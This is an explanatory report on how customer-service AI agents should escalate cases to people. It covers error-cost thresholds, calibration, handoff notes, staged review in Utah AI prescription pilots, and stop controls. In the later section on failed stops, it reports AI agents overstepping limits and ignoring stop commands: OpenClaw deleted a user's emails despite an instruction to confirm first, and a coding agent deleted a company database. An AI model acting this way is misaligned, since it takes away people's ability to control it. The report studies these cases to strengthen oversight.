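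Some decisions are clear, but mistakes in them would be serious. Sebastian and colleagues would let an agent make many of these within firm limits, with people watching for exceptions. One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company, lets agents act for customers in this way, for example by upgrading a phone plan. Its leaders first required that the company never get a price wrong for a customer. It also releases new agents to small groups of customers before everyone else.

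This approach would treat some of the retailer's cases differently. If the warehouse confirms that it never shipped a $620 order, the refund is large but there is nothing to interpret. An agent could probably pay it safely, but rule 3 sends it to a person. A $40 claim for a heater that "smelled a bit hot" is small, but somebody has to decide whether it is a safety complaint. That ambiguity is a good reason to keep rule 2 regardless of the amount. Cases like the unshipped order are a reason to reconsider rule 3 one day, though the interviews only describe what companies do and don't compare the results.

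### Sorting case by case

Sorting claims by category treats every claim in a category alike, so easy claims wait in a queue and difficult ones may go through without review. The alternative is to estimate the chance of error on each claim and weigh the downsides of leaving it to the agent against those of involving a person.

Let e be the agent's chance of error on the case and L the cost of an error. If the agent acts alone, errors cost e × L on average. A review costs c whatever the outcome, and the reviewer also makes mistakes, with a chance of h. Sending the case to a person therefore costs c + h × L on average. Escalation is cheaper when

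e × L > c + h × L

Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold for the agent's chance of error:

e > c/L + h

Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the retailer $60, a review costs $6, and reviewers are wrong 2% of the time. The threshold in rule 5 is then 6/60 + 0.02, or 12%, where the agent's decision and a person's review both cost $7.20 on average. If the agent settles a missing-parcel claim with a 5% chance of error, the expected cost is $3, so a review would waste money. At 20%, the agent's expected cost is $12, so the claim should go to a person.

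A manager can check the reasoning without the algebra. The retailer pays for a review when the mistakes it is likely to prevent would cost more than the review. For a typical small refund, the break-even point is when the agent would get about one case in eight wrong.

The threshold rises to 32% if an error costs $20 and falls to 8% if an error costs $100. Using 12% for all small refunds is therefore a simplification, and the retailer could do better by letting the software calculate a threshold from the amount. Below about $6.12, a review costs more than it could save, even if the agent is certain to be wrong.

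At the other extreme, suppose mishandling an injury claim costs $50,000. The cost of review then raises the threshold by only about 0.01 percentage points, so the case should go to whoever is less likely to be wrong. Nobody can estimate an agent's chance of error on rare injury claims that precisely, so the retailer applies rule 2 first and sends all such claims to a person without using the estimate.

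L has to include the customer's loss, as well as the complaint and lost business that may follow. A wrong decision can also be a refusal, and a retailer that counts only its own money would treat refusing a fair $60 claim as a $60 saving. The cost of a review should also include the customer's wait. If a delay costs $3 in goodwill, the threshold rises from 12% to 17%. The formula assumes that the reviewer judges the case afresh, so the 2% will be too optimistic if tired staff approve whatever the agent proposes.

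In *How We Decide When an Agent Hands Off to a Human*, Chris Fitkin, whose firm builds agents for businesses, suggests a simpler rule, recommending an approval step wherever reversing a wrong action costs more than waiting for a person. That comparison leaves out how likely the action is to be wrong. If an error costs $60 and a review costs $6, staff would have to review every refund, including those the agent gets right 99% of the time. The rule is sensible for an agent's first weeks, when nobody knows its error rate, but expensive to keep after that.

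#### The reject option and learning to defer

The engineer C. K. Chow analysed this kind of calculation in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters, that could refuse to classify a doubtful item. Chow showed that the best policy is to reject an item when the chance that the most likely answer is wrong exceeds a threshold set by the costs of errors and rejections. If a correct answer costs nothing, the threshold is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error, which would be 10% for the retailer. The other two percentage points in rule 5 come from the reviewer's own mistakes, which Chow's fixed cost of rejection doesn't count separately.

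*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018), a paper on "learning to defer", proposed training a model to take account of the person who will receive the cases it passes on. This matters because a reviewer who is usually excellent may be weak on certain cases. Suppose that a clerk is wrong on 2% of missing parcels but 15% of claims about faulty electronics. The threshold for sending this clerk an electronics claim is then 25%, so if the agent has a 20% chance of error, it should keep the claim or pass it to someone who knows electronics. Measuring h for each type of case is difficult because the retailer can learn it only by having a second person recheck some of the clerk's decisions.

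### When the agent's confidence is wrong

All of this depends on e, which the software can only estimate, often from the model's stated confidence. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

Poor calibration can make the threshold fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the agent gives a group of claims 90% confidence but is right on only 75% of them. The software calculates a 10% chance of error, which is below the 12% threshold, and lets the agent pay. The real chance is 25%, so each claim costs the retailer $15 on average instead of $7.20 for a review. Over a hundred claims, the extra cost is $780.

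Staff can't discover this from the cases they receive, because the overconfident mistakes never reach them. Someone has to check a random sample of the claims the agent settled alone. The sample needn't be large. Out of 100 claims given 90% confidence, a well-calibrated agent would get about 10 wrong, give or take a few, and 25 errors would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The retailer could then treat "90%" from this agent as 75%, and the software would escalate those claims.

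The agent's confidence estimates also have to be noticeably lower for the claims it gets wrong, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. An agent that gives every claim 90% confidence and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for sorting. With a threshold below 90%, no claim goes to a person, including the one in ten that the agent gets wrong.

Language models may be poor at predicting their own mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's confidence on a multiple-choice test closely matched its accuracy after initial training, but that later training to prepare it for users weakened the match. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests encourage models to guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". GPT-4 is now an old model, and neither paper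 measures how well a current agent can predict its own mistakes over a whole task.

A task with several steps is more likely to go wrong than any one of its steps. Suppose a refund takes five steps, such as finding the order and reading the policy, and the agent gets each one right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the refund has about a 14% chance of going wrong, so it should go to a person. An agent that reports only its confidence in the last step would put that chance at 3%.

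Fitkin responds to these problems by separating the agent's confidence from what he calls alignment, or how often staff agreed with its proposals. He uses only alignment to decide whether to give the agent more autonomy on a type of task, which is a good safeguard against overconfidence. But alignment is an average over a type of task, and rule 5 requires an estimate for each claim. It is best to combine the two by using the record of staff decisions to correct the agent's stated confidence.

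Some triggers don't need a confidence estimate. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) describes a separate monitoring program that hands a task to a person if the agent takes unusually long or repeats the same tool call with the same details, for example more than three times. The prototype made only three handoffs in 517 runs, too few to show how well these triggers work. IMDA also recommends requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. These checks can catch an agent that is stuck or behaving oddly, but they won't catch one that quickly and confidently pays the wrong amount.

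### Staffing the escalations

The threshold also determines how much staff time the retailer needs. If it receives 2,000 claims a day and escalates 15% of them, people must review 300 claims. At six minutes each, the reviews take 30 hours of work a day. At the $6 per review assumed earlier, they cost $1,800 a day.

Four people working seven and a half hours each can cover thirty hours of work only if claims arrive evenly and nobody takes a break. If a third of the day's escalations arrive in two hours after lunch, there are ten hours of work to do in that time, and customers will start to wait unless five people are on duty at once.

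Small changes in the escalation rate have large effects on staffing. At 20%, the same retailer needs 40 staff hours a day, and at 32% it needs 64. Escalated claims may also take longer than the claims staff handled before, because the agent now handles the easy ones. A manager who plans with the old average of, say, four minutes a claim would schedule 20 hours a day for work that takes 30.

When staff can't keep up, the $6 figure is too low because each review delays another. If the delay raises the cost of a review to $12, the formula gives a threshold of 22%, and the agent should settle more claims alone until the queue clears. The retailer could make that change deliberately and record it. Otherwise staff will probably rush, spending two minutes on each claim instead of six, which saves the same time but makes errors more likely on every claim, including the most serious.

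Reviewers with a fixed number of hours save the most by starting with the claims that have the largest expected saving, (e − h) × L, per minute of work. If L equals the amount of the claim, the expected saving is $14.40 for a $90 claim with an 18% chance of error and $7 for a $25 claim with a 30% chance. The $90 claim would come first, even though the agent is less sure of the $25 claim.

### What an escalation rate can show

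Companies often report the share of cases that go to a person, called the escalation rate, because it is easy to count. The best-known recent figure comes from Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (August 2026), which analyzed how businesses used the company's Agentforce agents from February 2025 to April 2026. The index reports that the escalation rate held steady at 32% while the agents came to handle 170 times more customer service chats, and that they solved 7 out of 10 without human help.

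Fitkin notes that 70% and 32% add up to more than 100%. The two figures may have different denominators, as Fitkin concludes, but rounding 68% to 70% would explain it just as well. More importantly, Salesforce doesn't define "solved", so a chat in which the customer gave up without asking for a person could count as a success.

The figures also cover only businesses that had agents running in every month of the period, so a company that switched its agent off after a bad month isn't in the data. Willing (2026), in *Salesforce Says Agentforce Adoption Is Accelerating*, points out that the figures therefore describe committed users, and that measures of activity don't show whether customers are better off. The 32% is therefore a poor target for a retailer that is just starting to use agents.

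A steady escalation rate can't establish that quality hasn't suffered, as Salesforce says when it presents the rate under the heading of deepening trust. Suppose the refund agent would get 200 of its 2,000 daily claims wrong if left alone, and it escalates 300 claims a day. If its estimates are good, those 300 might include 150 of the 200 errors, leaving 50 wrong decisions among the 1,700 claims it settles. If it escalates at random, the 300 will include only about 30 errors, leaving about 170. The escalation rate is 15% in both cases, but at $60 an error, escalating at random costs the retailer about $7,200 more a day.

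A steady overall escalation rate can also hide a change in the work. In spring, the retailer might receive 1,600 claims a day for missing parcels and 400 for damaged goods, and escalate 10% of the first kind and 35% of the second, for a total of 300, or 15%. If the agent improves by autumn, those rates might fall to 5% and 25%. But if damaged goods then account for half of the 2,000 claims, the total is still 300, or 15%. Something similar may have happened among Salesforce's customers, whose agents went from two skills to six on average during 2025. Fitkin recommends asking a supplier for the rate by type of task, which would reveal such a change.

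The total is still worth watching because it determines how many staff the retailer needs, and a sudden change is a warning. If escalations fall from 15% to 6% in the week after a supplier updates the model, either the agent has become much better or it has become overconfident. Fitkin argues that a rate near zero for consequential work is just as suspect, because the missing escalations may turn up later as reversed payments and repeat calls. To tell the difference, the retailer also needs to know the share of escalated claims that needed a person and the share of unescalated claims that the agent got wrong. Measuring the second share again requires a random check.

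### Reviewing less as evidence grows

An organisation with no record of its agent's mistakes can have a person check everything at first, then check less. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York startup, began a one-year pilot there in which an AI app, rather than a doctor, writes prescriptions for acne treatments. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their faces and enter their medical history, and the app picks from eight creams and gels.

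The pilot sorts both by kind of case and case by case. It covers only adults with mild to moderate acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists severe acne and oral medicines among the exclusions, along with patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. In individual cases, the app refers the patient to a physician if its confidence is too low to recommend a treatment, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. Patients also check in every week, and the company's medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that those who aren't improving move to a clinician.

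For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400, the app sends the prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards. After the 500th patient, physicians check only a sample. News reports differ on the last two stages. HealthDay reports weekly reviews followed by monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions, while KDXU reports daily reviews followed by a weekly sample.

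After 100 patients, the review moves from before the prescription to a week after it, so it can no longer stop a bad prescription and can only shorten the time a patient spends using the wrong cream. That is tolerable because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be a poor arrangement for a drug that could do serious harm in a day.

A hundred patients is also limited evidence. Even if physicians found no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, since a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of handling 100 patients without a mistake. After 500 cases without a mistake, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. Nolla's adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That helps, but live patients may take worse photographs and leave things out of their medical history.

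The reported stages depend on the number of patients, so they guarantee a minimum amount of evidence but don't set a standard for it. According to Cybernews, Nolla does have to report how often its physicians agree with the app, and it must report adverse events within 24 hours. An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, shows why a standard matters. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a similar plan, in which physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

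Whether 91% agreement is good enough depends on why the physicians disagreed in the other 9% of cases. They may have caught dangerous renewals, or they may have been more cautious than necessary. They also work for Doctronic, and the sample was small, so the state has begun an independent review. Fitkin says his clients typically require about 95% agreement before an agent acts alone. By that standard, Doctronic's system would stay under review no matter how many patients it had seen.

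Doctors' organisations have objected to the pilots. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools shouldn't practise medicine on their own and that he doubts they can meet the standards required of humans. Utah's medical licensing board protested that the state had not consulted it about Doctronic. The state kept the Doctronic pilot but removed two drugs from the list. In Nolla's pilot, a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

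The retailer could copy the staged approach and improve on it. Staff might approve the first 500 small refunds, check the next 2,000 after payment, and then check a random 5% of the rest. The retailer should also decide in advance what would make it go back a stage, such as more than 12 errors in 100 checked refunds or a new model from the supplier.

Staged review is harder to explain because the correct description changes over time. A doctor approves the prescription for Nolla's 60th patient before the patient collects it, but may not have approved the 600th patient's by then. Both patients see the same app, and HealthDay notes that every prescription carries a clinician's name even though no clinician writes it. Unless the app explains the current stage, a patient who reads that name will probably assume more review than took place.

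### Tasks people would rather keep

Tiers and thresholds both involve a person only when that is expected to prevent enough errors to justify the effort. People may have other reasons for wanting to do a task themselves or have another person do it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (November 2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. Each person rated how much of one task from each area they would want an AI system to do, from none (0) to all of it (4).

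Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages, and mental health and emotional support (1.51) had the lowest. People wanted no automation in 32% of answers about mental health tasks, compared with 10% for travel. The averages don't show how sharply people disagreed in some areas. For personal finance, 19% of answers were "none" and 17% were "the entire amount", so no single setting would suit everyone.

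Wheeler and colleagues then tested which attitudes were linked to wanting more automation, holding the others constant. Trust in the agent mattered most. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with wanting 0.47 points more automation. People who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less, by 0.08 points for each point of worry. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference, and neither did how strongly people thought the task affected their own long-term well-being or identity. That last result fits poorly with risk tiers, which are based on the idea that the stakes should decide who does the work.

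This doesn't show that people ignore risk, because they may trust an agent less when a mistake would be serious. The effect of the stakes would then be counted as an effect of trust. The questionnaire gave people who wanted little or no automation eight reasons to choose from, including serious consequences of a mistake, a need for empathy, the personal nature of the task and simply enjoying it. Wheeler and colleagues don't report how many people chose each reason, so readers can't tell how often enjoyment outweighed fear of errors.

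Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who accepted some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. About two-thirds of the usable answers involved help or collaboration, 48% involved the AI carrying out the task or acting for the person, and 26% combined the two. The researchers conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work but a person keeps the final say. Some answers fit this well, such as a request to approve any appointment before the agent confirms it. But only 9% of the answers included an explicit request for review, approval or some other form of control, so the conclusion goes further than this part of the evidence supports. People may have taken such control for granted, though, and not mentioned it.

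The participants were judging imaginary agents, and 62% already had a positive view of AI. They were also deciding whether to hand over their own tasks, whereas a retailer's customer would never have processed the refund personally, and the retailer has already decided to use an agent. Enjoying the task is hardly a reason for customers to keep refund claims away from an agent, but wanting human judgement or empathy may be.

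A customer might return a $45 coat bought for a parent who has since died. The amount is small, the returns policy is clear, and the agent's chance of error may be 2%. These facts all favour using the agent, but the customer may still want to deal with a person. Estimates of error won't identify this case. The retailer could add bereavement to the subjects in rule 2, which would take a few more minutes of staff time each day, or rely on rule 1 and hope that the customer asks for a person.

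## How control passes from agent to person and back

A customer who returns a late parent's coat and asks for a person meets the condition in rule 1, so the case should go to a member of staff. The agent then has to stop, a particular staff member has to pick up the case, and that person has to find out what has already happened. Any of these steps can fail even when the decision to escalate was right.

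### Handoffs, interruptions, takeovers and questions

Staff need a narrow definition of "handoff" because they have to know who is responsible for the case afterwards. People tend to use the word more broadly, for any moment when a person gets involved.

| Kind | Who starts it | What happens to the agent's work | Who is responsible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | Usually the agent or a rule | The agent stops and passes on the task with its information | The person who accepts the task |
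| Interruption | A person | The agent pauses or stops, and nobody has picked up the task yet | The person who interrupted, until someone restarts, reassigns or ends the work |
| Takeover | A person | The person does the work directly, in the same records or on the same screen | The person who took over |
| Question during work | The agent | The agent uses the answer and carries on | Whoever was responsible before |

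An approval step is different again, because the agent has a finished proposal and can't carry it out until someone decides.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and treated interruption and takeover as separate controls. They point out that designers who add a pause button must also decide whether the agent should abort an action in progress, finish the current step or undo it. The best choice depends on the action. If the refund agent has already told the bank to pay $60 when a clerk presses pause, aborting could leave the money on its way and the order marked as not refunded, and the next clerk might pay again. It is safer for the agent to finish that step, record it and then stop. An agent that is deleting files should abort at once, since each further step deletes more of them.

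When an agent asks a person a question, it needs a plan for what to do if nobody replies. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, call such a question a "whisper". It has fixed options, a deadline and a default answer that applies if nobody replies in time. In one of their examples, a customer with two open orders asks to cancel one without saying which, and the agent asks a member of staff instead of guessing. The default deserves as much thought as the question, because busy staff will often let it apply. If the refund agent asks "refund or replacement?" and the default is "refund", the agent pays out money when nobody replies, so "pass the case to a person" would be a better default.

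### A handoff step by step

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a $30 kettle. The agent finds the order, tells the customer that it qualifies and prepares the refund. At 14:03, before the agent pays, the customer adds that the handle came off and boiling water spilled on their hand. Rule 2 now applies, and the retailer's procedure has eight steps.

| Step | What happens | Who is responsible | If nobody responds |
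|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | The agent recognises the injury and flags the case | Head of customer service, who owns the rules | If the agent misses the injury, a keyword filter is the only other check |
| 2. Safe pause | Payment software finishes any payment already sent, then blocks new ones on the order | The payments team | The block stays until a person lifts it |
| 3. Notice to the customer | A fixed message says that a person will reply by 15:00 and asks the customer to stop using the kettle | Shift lead, who has to keep the promise | The case goes ahead whether or not the customer answers |
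| 4. Choice of recipient | Software offers the case to a clerk with training in safety complaints | Shift lead | If no trained clerk is on duty, the shift lead gets the case |
| 5. Handoff note | Software and agent fill in the note | Shift lead | If the note is missing, the clerk works from the transcript |
| 6. Acceptance | The clerk accepts the case, or declines it with a reason | Shift lead until the clerk accepts | After 10 minutes the case goes to the shift lead, and after 20 to the head of customer service |
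| 7. Work by the person | The clerk contacts the customer and decides | The clerk | If the clerk goes off shift, the case goes back to the shift lead and not to the agent |
| 8. Return or closure | The clerk closes the case or gives the agent a specific task | The clerk | If the customer doesn't reply, the clerk sets a date to try again |

A person is responsible for every step, including those that software carries out, because nobody can hold a program to account for a lost case. A case is easiest to lose between the trigger and acceptance, when the agent has stopped, no clerk has started and the customer is waiting. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* describes the familiar result: the customer repeats the whole story and then finds that nobody owns the problem. In this process, the shift lead owns every case that no clerk has accepted.

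The time limits are invented, and a real retailer would have to base them on its staffing. A promise to reply within an hour may be realistic at eleven in the morning but not during the rush after lunch. A notice that estimates the wait from the current queue is more accurate than one that promises a fixed time.

The agent should never resume a case just because no one has responded. If no clerk has accepted the kettle case by midnight, the refund should still be on hold, however small. If the system paid automatically after a long wait, refunds would go out without approval whenever there were too few clerks to review them.

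Mistakes can also happen when a person returns a case to the agent. Suppose the clerk pays the $30 by hand, then returns the case so that the agent can settle an ordinary claim for a missing $12 mug from the same order. If the agent still has the refund it prepared earlier, it may pay the $30 again. The $100 limit wouldn't prevent this, since the three payments total only $72. The clerk therefore has to cancel the prepared refund and return one named task, "settle the claim for the mug", with a record of what has changed.

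### The handoff note

The clerk who accepts the kettle case would see something like this:

| Part | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | One kettle, $30, delivered on 24 November 2026. The customer asked for a refund at 14:01. At 14:03 the customer wrote: "the handle came off and I got boiling water on my hand". | Order records and the customer's messages |
| Agent's inferences (unchecked) | The handle was probably faulty. The burn is probably minor, because the customer did not mention treatment. | The model |
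| Actions already taken | Told the customer that the order qualifies for a refund. Prepared a $30 refund, now on hold. Sent the safety notice at 14:04, with a promise to reply by 15:00. Paid nothing. | Message and payment logs |
| Decision needed by 15:00 | Should the retailer pay now? Does the product safety team need to see the case? Should someone collect the kettle for inspection? | Fixed questions for rule 2 |

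It is a fact that the customer wrote those words, but nobody has confirmed that the handle came off. The agent's guess that the burn was minor is more dangerous. The customer never said so, but if the note read "customer reports minor burn", a busy clerk would have no reason to check. Labelling the guess as an inference would prompt the clerk to ask about the burn.

TechTarget has a similar list of what should be handed over with a case: the transcript, account history, actions taken, reason for escalation, suggested next steps and any risk flags. The list covers most of what a clerk needs, but it doesn't separate what the records show from what the agent inferred.

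The "Source" column is there because the model shouldn't write the whole note. Software can copy the order details and the list of payments straight from the records. If the model wrote those parts, it could wrongly report that it had paid nothing, and the clerk would pay a second time.

### Full transcript or summary

A clerk could read the entire conversation instead, but at 240 words a minute, a 1,200-word chat takes five of the six minutes the retailer allows for a review. A 120-word note takes half a minute. For 300 escalations a day, reading the notes takes two and a half hours in total, while reading the full chats would take 25.

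The saving comes with a risk that clerks can't see. Suppose that one summary in 50 omits or misstates something that would have changed the decision. At 300 cases a day, that makes six flawed summaries, and they look just like the other 294. A summary may also repeat the agent's own misreading of a case. If a customer writes that a kettle "nearly took my hand off" and the agent treats this as a figure of speech, it might escalate the case only because it is unsure about the refund. Its summary would then probably describe an unhappy customer and a doubtful claim, and a clerk who relied on it would make the same mistake.

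A transcript is also incomplete because it contains what the agent told the customer, but not necessarily what its tools did. For example, "I've issued your refund" may appear in the chat even though the payment failed.

A sensible compromise is a short note that quotes the customer wherever the decision depends on their words, with a link from each quotation to the full conversation. Clerks would read the whole transcript for rule 2 cases, which are few and serious. For the rest, someone could compare a random sample of summaries with their transcripts each week to check whether the real error rate is near one in 50.

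### Acceptance and abstention on the record

The retailer can enforce its ten-minute limit only if its systems record when a clerk accepts a case. CHAP treats acceptance as a separate event. Agents and people work in a shared workspace, where a program called the Coordinator checks each message against the sender's authority and adds it to a log that only grows, so even a correction is a new entry. The sample log for one refund case has 15 entries, starting when a supervisor assigns the case and the agent accepts it. The agent asks whether to refund or replace the item, gets an answer and submits a draft. A reviewer changes the wording and the amount of credit, two colleagues vote to approve the larger credit, and a second agent issues it.

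In a handoff, one party proposes the transfer, the other accepts it, and the Coordinator reassigns the task. Shahid and colleagues illustrate this with a support team that changes shift at three in the morning. The outgoing lead passes on three tickets and notes that one needs no action, one is with the legal team, and the third has an agent's draft that nobody should approve as it stands because it quotes an outdated shipping policy. Although this handoff is between people, a clerk who receives a case from an agent needs the same kind of warning.

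When an agent declines to decide a case, it can record an abstention under a category such as insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies or a limit on its authority. The abstention then escalates the case to a suitable person or group. Without such a record, an agent that has declined a case can look the same as one that has crashed or is still working. The categories can also help the retailer find recurring problems. If half the abstentions on damaged goods are for insufficient evidence, the retailer may only need to ask customers for a photograph.

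People can abstain too. A clerk with no training in safety complaints can decline the kettle case and explain why, which is much better than leaving it open until the shift ends.

The log can show that a clerk accepted the case at 14:09, but not that the clerk read the note. Shahid and colleagues say the protocol offers no defence against a person who approves something without reading it. They also advise against putting sensitive details in a permanent log, so the retailer should store the description of the injury elsewhere and include only a reference to it in the log. CHAP is still at version 0.2, and its designers list trials in real organisations as future work.

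### Whether the recipient has understood

Current products put more effort into delivering information than into checking that the person receiving it understands it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026), a design proposal published in November, looks at the documentation for three of them. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes the conversation history and relevant data to a human representative. Intercom's Fin can add an AI-generated summary. Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the complete email thread. The documentation describes no test of whether the person understands this context. The three products are illustrations rather than a survey, and companies that use them may run their own checks.

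Zhu and colleagues propose a "tested handover", in which the people receiving the work explain its scope, apply the relevant knowledge and identify open questions before anyone relies on the transfer. They have not tried it. They acknowledge that someone can pass such a check without understanding everything, and that records of individual competence can become intrusive.

Hospitals provide better evidence about handoffs. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied paediatric units at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, where junior doctors hand over their patients at each change of shift. The programme, I-PASS, gives every handoff the same five parts: illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and a synthesis by the receiver, who restates the main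 points. The hospitals also trained doctors in the method, and senior staff observed handoffs and gave feedback.

The researchers compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the change. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed a patient, fell from 4.7 to 3.3, a drop of 30%. Non-preventable adverse events hardly changed, which suggests that the later patients weren't simply easier to treat. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

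The study had no comparison group, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme introduced several measures together, so the study can't show how much the restating contributed. It is therefore evidence for a fixed structure backed by training and observation, but much weaker evidence for a template that a retailer adds to its software without that support.

The doctors could question a colleague who had seen the patient, but a clerk who questions the agent about a refund may get another plausible mistake. Restating the note shows that the clerk has understood it, but doesn't catch errors in the note itself, such as a burn wrongly described as minor. The retailer could still reasonably ask clerks for a one-line restatement on rule 2 cases, where a misunderstanding could have serious consequences. It could also add a contingency plan to its note, as in the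 doctors' handoffs, such as "If the customer says the burn is getting worse, phone the shift lead."

### How long a takeover takes

Someone who takes over from an agent may have to catch up with work that is still in progress. Researchers have studied this problem closely in cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) prompted 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control from the automation at motorway speed, when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower if they had been reading. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of just under three seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they had a device in their hands.

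People who take control quickly don't necessarily do it well. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take Over!*, gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of a hazard. Drivers with the shorter warning acted sooner but generally drove worse. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers' steering could take 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they resumed control. Drivers did better when control came back at regular, predictable intervals.

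These times don't apply to a refund desk, because steering is a physical skill, most of the experiments took place in simulators, and a refund can be put on hold while a moving car can't. The more general lesson, that having control is different from being ready to use it, probably does apply. A clerk who clicks "accept" at 14:09 has only started to catch up. Eriksson and Stanton's results also varied widely, so a deadline based on the average would leave slower people to act before they were ready. The retailer can measure how long its own clerks take from accepting a case to making a decision that holds up on review, and plan for the slower ones.

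A person cannot take over in time to stop a very fast action, so only a limit that applies before the action can help. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in about nine seconds. Some of the drivers needed longer than that to resume control, even though they were already at the wheel.

### When the agent doesn't stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting her messages anyway. She sent several commands, starting with "do not do that", but none worked. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*. She finally stopped it by shutting down the processes on the computer where it was running, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents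 the keys to her emails*.

Two separate things had failed. Her instruction to confirm first had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was too large for it, as Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task fills that space, the software compresses the earlier material, a process called compaction. Because hers was an instructed limit, it stopped working when the compressed version left out the instruction.

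Her commands to stop failed for a different reason. A reply to her post explained that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task, though she would have needed to repeat it if several tasks were waiting. Yue had sent variations on it, but never the word alone. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) describe a test version dated 24 February that added "please stop", "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list of phrases that halt the agent. Each phrase still has to be the whole message, so that the agent doesn't halt when someone mentions a bus stop. But a person in a panic is unlikely to remember the approved wording, and a button would avoid the problem.

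The details come largely from Yue's own posts, and accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says the agent "attempted" to delete emails, while Wang and colleagues report that it irreversibly deleted more than 200.

Wang and colleagues count the case among 42 of their 695 incidents (6%) that involved an intervention or handoff failure. In these incidents, someone recognised the problem, but trying to stop or overrule the agent, escalate the problem or transfer the work to a person didn't restore human control. Twenty-five of the incidents were in the low-autonomy band, where the typical case was a chatbot that carried on after the user objected. For instance, some users of the companion app Replika reported that its sexual advances continued or grew worse after they rejected them. The other 17 were in the high-autonomy band. At an Australian telecoms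 company, a bot that managed faults kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it could not undo the journeys already made.

The count of 42, like the study's other counts, can't be used to estimate how often stops fail. It is even less useful for studying failed handoffs, because the cases that Wang and colleagues describe in this category are all attempts to make a system stop or change course. A failed handoff that leaves a customer waiting in a queue nobody is watching also rarely makes the news.

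People who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation with the agent. Yue ran to another computer. In Germany, police entered a flat to unplug an Alexa speaker that was playing music at full volume at two in the morning, after its owner had failed to silence it from his phone. The retailer's staff should therefore have a stop button that cuts off the agent's access to the payment software, so that they can stop payments even if messages fail to stop the agent. They should test the button on a full day's queue of claims, with several refunds in progress, then check which payments went through.

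## What a human approval step controls

With an approval step, an agent can't act until a person agrees. This should catch problems earlier than a stop button, which helps only if somebody notices that something is going wrong. Organisations often describe the step as "a human reviews it", which could mean that a clerk studies each refund for six minutes or clicks "approve" every ten seconds. The description therefore doesn't guarantee that wrong decisions will be caught, although customers and managers tend to take it that way.

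### Conditions for an effective review

A reviewer can stop a mistake only if they have enough information to recognise it, the competence to judge it, enough time to review it, and the authority to refuse. They also have to act before the mistake takes effect. Any of these conditions could fail when staff approve the agent's $100–$500 refunds under rule 4.

Suppose the agent proposes a $240 refund for a coat that arrived torn. If the approval screen shows only an order number, an amount and two buttons, the clerk can check little except the price. To judge the claim, the clerk needs the customer's photograph, the relevant line of the returns policy and a list of earlier refunds on the order. IMDA advises using short approval requests that make the risk clear, with useful extras such as a confidence score, instead of long logs. The score could also do harm, since a clerk who sees "95% confident"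 may not open the photograph.

Even with the photograph, a clerk who knows clothing may be unable to tell whether a laptop's screen has a manufacturing defect or was damaged in a fall. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but lack the expertise to check it.

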